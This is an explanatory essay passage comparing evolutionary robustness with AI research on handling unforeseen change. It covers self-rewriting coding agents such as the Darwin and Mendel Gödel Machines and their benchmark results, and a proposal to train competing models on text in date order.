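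The immune system is a better example of readiness for things that no ancestor met. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (Erden and Faltings, 2025) describes how the body makes a great variety of immune cells, multiplies those that recognise an invader, and introduces mutations that improve the fit. The body can fight a new pathogen without an inherited response to it because evolution has produced a search process that runs during an animal's life. The problem still has a familiar form, since there is always a foreign molecule to recognise, and the search takes days, which is too slow for some patients.

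### Survivorship

Most species that have ever lived are extinct, so studying only living species gives a biased sample. Likewise, many species travel in ships' ballast water, but people tend to notice only those that survive the trip and cause problems such as clogged pipes.

A lineage can survive many changes by luck alone. Suppose 1,024 lineages face ten changes, and each lineage has an even chance of surviving each change. On average, one lineage will survive all ten, but its chance of surviving an eleventh is still one half.

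The filter has a greater effect if some lineages really are hardier than others. Suppose that half of the 1,024 lineages survive each change with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.5. After ten changes, about 179 of the hardy lineages remain, and usually one or none of the others. Nearly every survivor now has a 90% chance of surviving the next change, even though the process involved no foresight.

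This second calculation assumes that whatever helped with earlier changes will help with the next one. By that reasoning, trilobites would have looked very safe for most of their history, but they went extinct. A long record is good evidence of robustness to the kinds of change it contains, and much weaker evidence about other kinds.

The robustness of evolution also differs from that of its products. Lehman and colleagues argue that life on Earth would probably survive even a full-scale nuclear war. It would survive because there are so many species, but that would not help the ones that died out. In the bacterial experiment, all four populations would have died out early if survivors had not replaced the extinct lineages. Someone who depends on a single AI system needs that system to keep working, so it helps them little if another design survives unless they can switch to it in time.

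Software has an advantage over biology here because developers can save every version, restore discarded ones, and let versions fail in a simulator, where failure does little harm. But a simulator can only expose them to surprises that somebody built into it.

### Populations of varied policies

Lehman and colleagues suggest starting with SMERL, an existing method that learns many different solutions to the same ordinary task. Developers would then test these solutions on unusual cases and discard the ones that fail. For instance, a walking robot might learn ten gaits, and developers could jam one of its legs to eliminate the gaits that rely on that leg. The remaining gaits might also work when the leg fails for some other reason.

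People or a language model would have to come up with the unusual cases, so the filter would act only on anticipated surprises. Lehman and colleagues think that using a language model to invent new training scenarios could help, but they similarly concede that it would still be a form of anticipate-and-train.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

Other researchers have tried to open up the search space. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with testing. Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and the program that gives it tools and instructions, and then repeats four steps:

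1. Choose an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. Have the agent read the records of its own test results and propose an improvement to its code.
3. Have it make the change, which produces a new agent.
4. Test the new agent on programming tasks, and add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of repair jobs from real Python projects, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The archive was important because two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents. A system that always built on its latest version did worse.

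These scores came from fixed benchmarks. Each new agent first attempted the same 10 tasks, and promising ones went on to larger fixed sets. Some improvements carried over to other tests. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score. But both benchmarks consist of programming tasks, and neither changed during the run.

The system therefore meets only some of the four conditions:

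| Condition | Simulated circuits | Bacteria | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open search space | Up to twelve gates | The whole genome | The agent's own code, but not the language model |
| Diversification | Random mutation | Mutation in eight lineages per population | An archive of all working versions |
| New situations from others | None | Yes, but always the same two | None |
| Filter | Score on the current goal | Survival of the lineage | Score on fixed tasks |

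Zhang and colleagues suggest that future versions could let the tasks evolve alongside the agents, which would address the weakest part of the comparison.

Successors have mostly improved the search method. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine addresses a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential to improve itself. It scores an agent partly on its descendants' results. If an agent solves 3 of 10 tasks and its descendants solve 40 of 60, the family's record is 43 of 70, or 61%. If another agent solves 5 of 10 and its descendants solve 10 of 40, that family's record is 30%. The system would usually develop the first agent further. This resembles the selection of lineages in the bacterial experiment, except that the descendants face the same benchmark as their ancestors.

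Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, changed the evidence that an agent uses when it edits itself. Earlier systems showed it one failed attempt at one task. Theirs can also show it attempts at two different tasks, or another lineage's attempt at the same task, which makes it easier to tell a general weakness from an accident. They compared it with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, using the same language model and the same number of tests:

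| Test | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, also used for evolution | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot, also used for evolution | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| Harder repair jobs, after evolving on Polyglot | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| Repair jobs in many languages, after evolving on Polyglot | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

The agents evolved on fixed sets of 60 tasks, so the gap between the two systems on SWE-bench is only three tasks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could do only a few independent runs. The third row is still a useful warning, because the Huxley-Gödel Machine gained 27 points on the benchmark it evolved on while its score fell on harder tasks. The Mendel Gödel Machine improved on both, so evolving on a fixed benchmark does not always produce a narrow agent.

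In the original Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that turns test results into instructions for the next change, and the agents could not edit it. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this procedure part of the code an agent can rewrite. They argue that adding another fixed level above it "merely shifts the issue upward", much as Lehman and colleagues say that meta-learning moves the assumption of an unchanging world from data to tasks. An editable procedure is especially useful outside programming, because getting better at writing poetry, for example, does not make an agent better at editing its own code.

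The agents learned improvements such as keeping a lasting memory and tracking their own performance. A procedure developed on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots also produced better agents for grading mathematical solutions, a task it had not practised. This is evidence that learning to improve can carry over to a new field. But although the agents could rewrite how they improved, the researchers state that the task distributions, the language models and the scoring methods used to judge improvement stayed fixed, as did the way parents were chosen in the main experiments.

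The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which builds and revises its own tools while trying to solve a software problem. It can therefore respond to difficulties as they arise, without waiting for another round of evolution.

### Competing models and data in date order

A benchmark made from history would at least change over time. Ordinary training mixes text from different years, so a language model never has to face 2020 with only earlier knowledge. Training competing models on text in date order, as Lehman and colleagues suggest, would change that. They don't set out a procedure, but one version would be:

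1. Train several models with different designs on text up to the end of 2015.
2. Score each on text from 2016 before it trains on any of that text.
3. Discard the worst models and make altered copies of the others.
4. Train all of them on the 2016 text, then repeat with 2017.

Unlike the standard objective, this one would distinguish between models that predict familiar text equally well but respond differently to new events. At the start of 2020, for example, it would favour models that could quickly work out from context what a new disease was and how it changed the meaning of other words, without anyone having to write a test about a pandemic.

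Ten yearly rounds provide only ten tests, which is a serious limit. If 1,024 equally good models competed, about one would beat the median in all ten by luck. Monthly rounds would provide more tests, but few months contain a major surprise. Each competing model also needs its own training run, which is very expensive for the largest systems.

The scheme also lacks one of the four conditions. The models cannot create new situations for one another, because the historical text stays the same whatever they do. Developers would already know what happened in 2020 when they chose the designs. To avoid this, they would have to fix the designs now and score them on text that people have yet to write, so each year of tests would take a year. Lehman and colleagues offer the scheme as a partial step, report no experiment with it, and think dealing with unforeseen change will ultimately take new insights.
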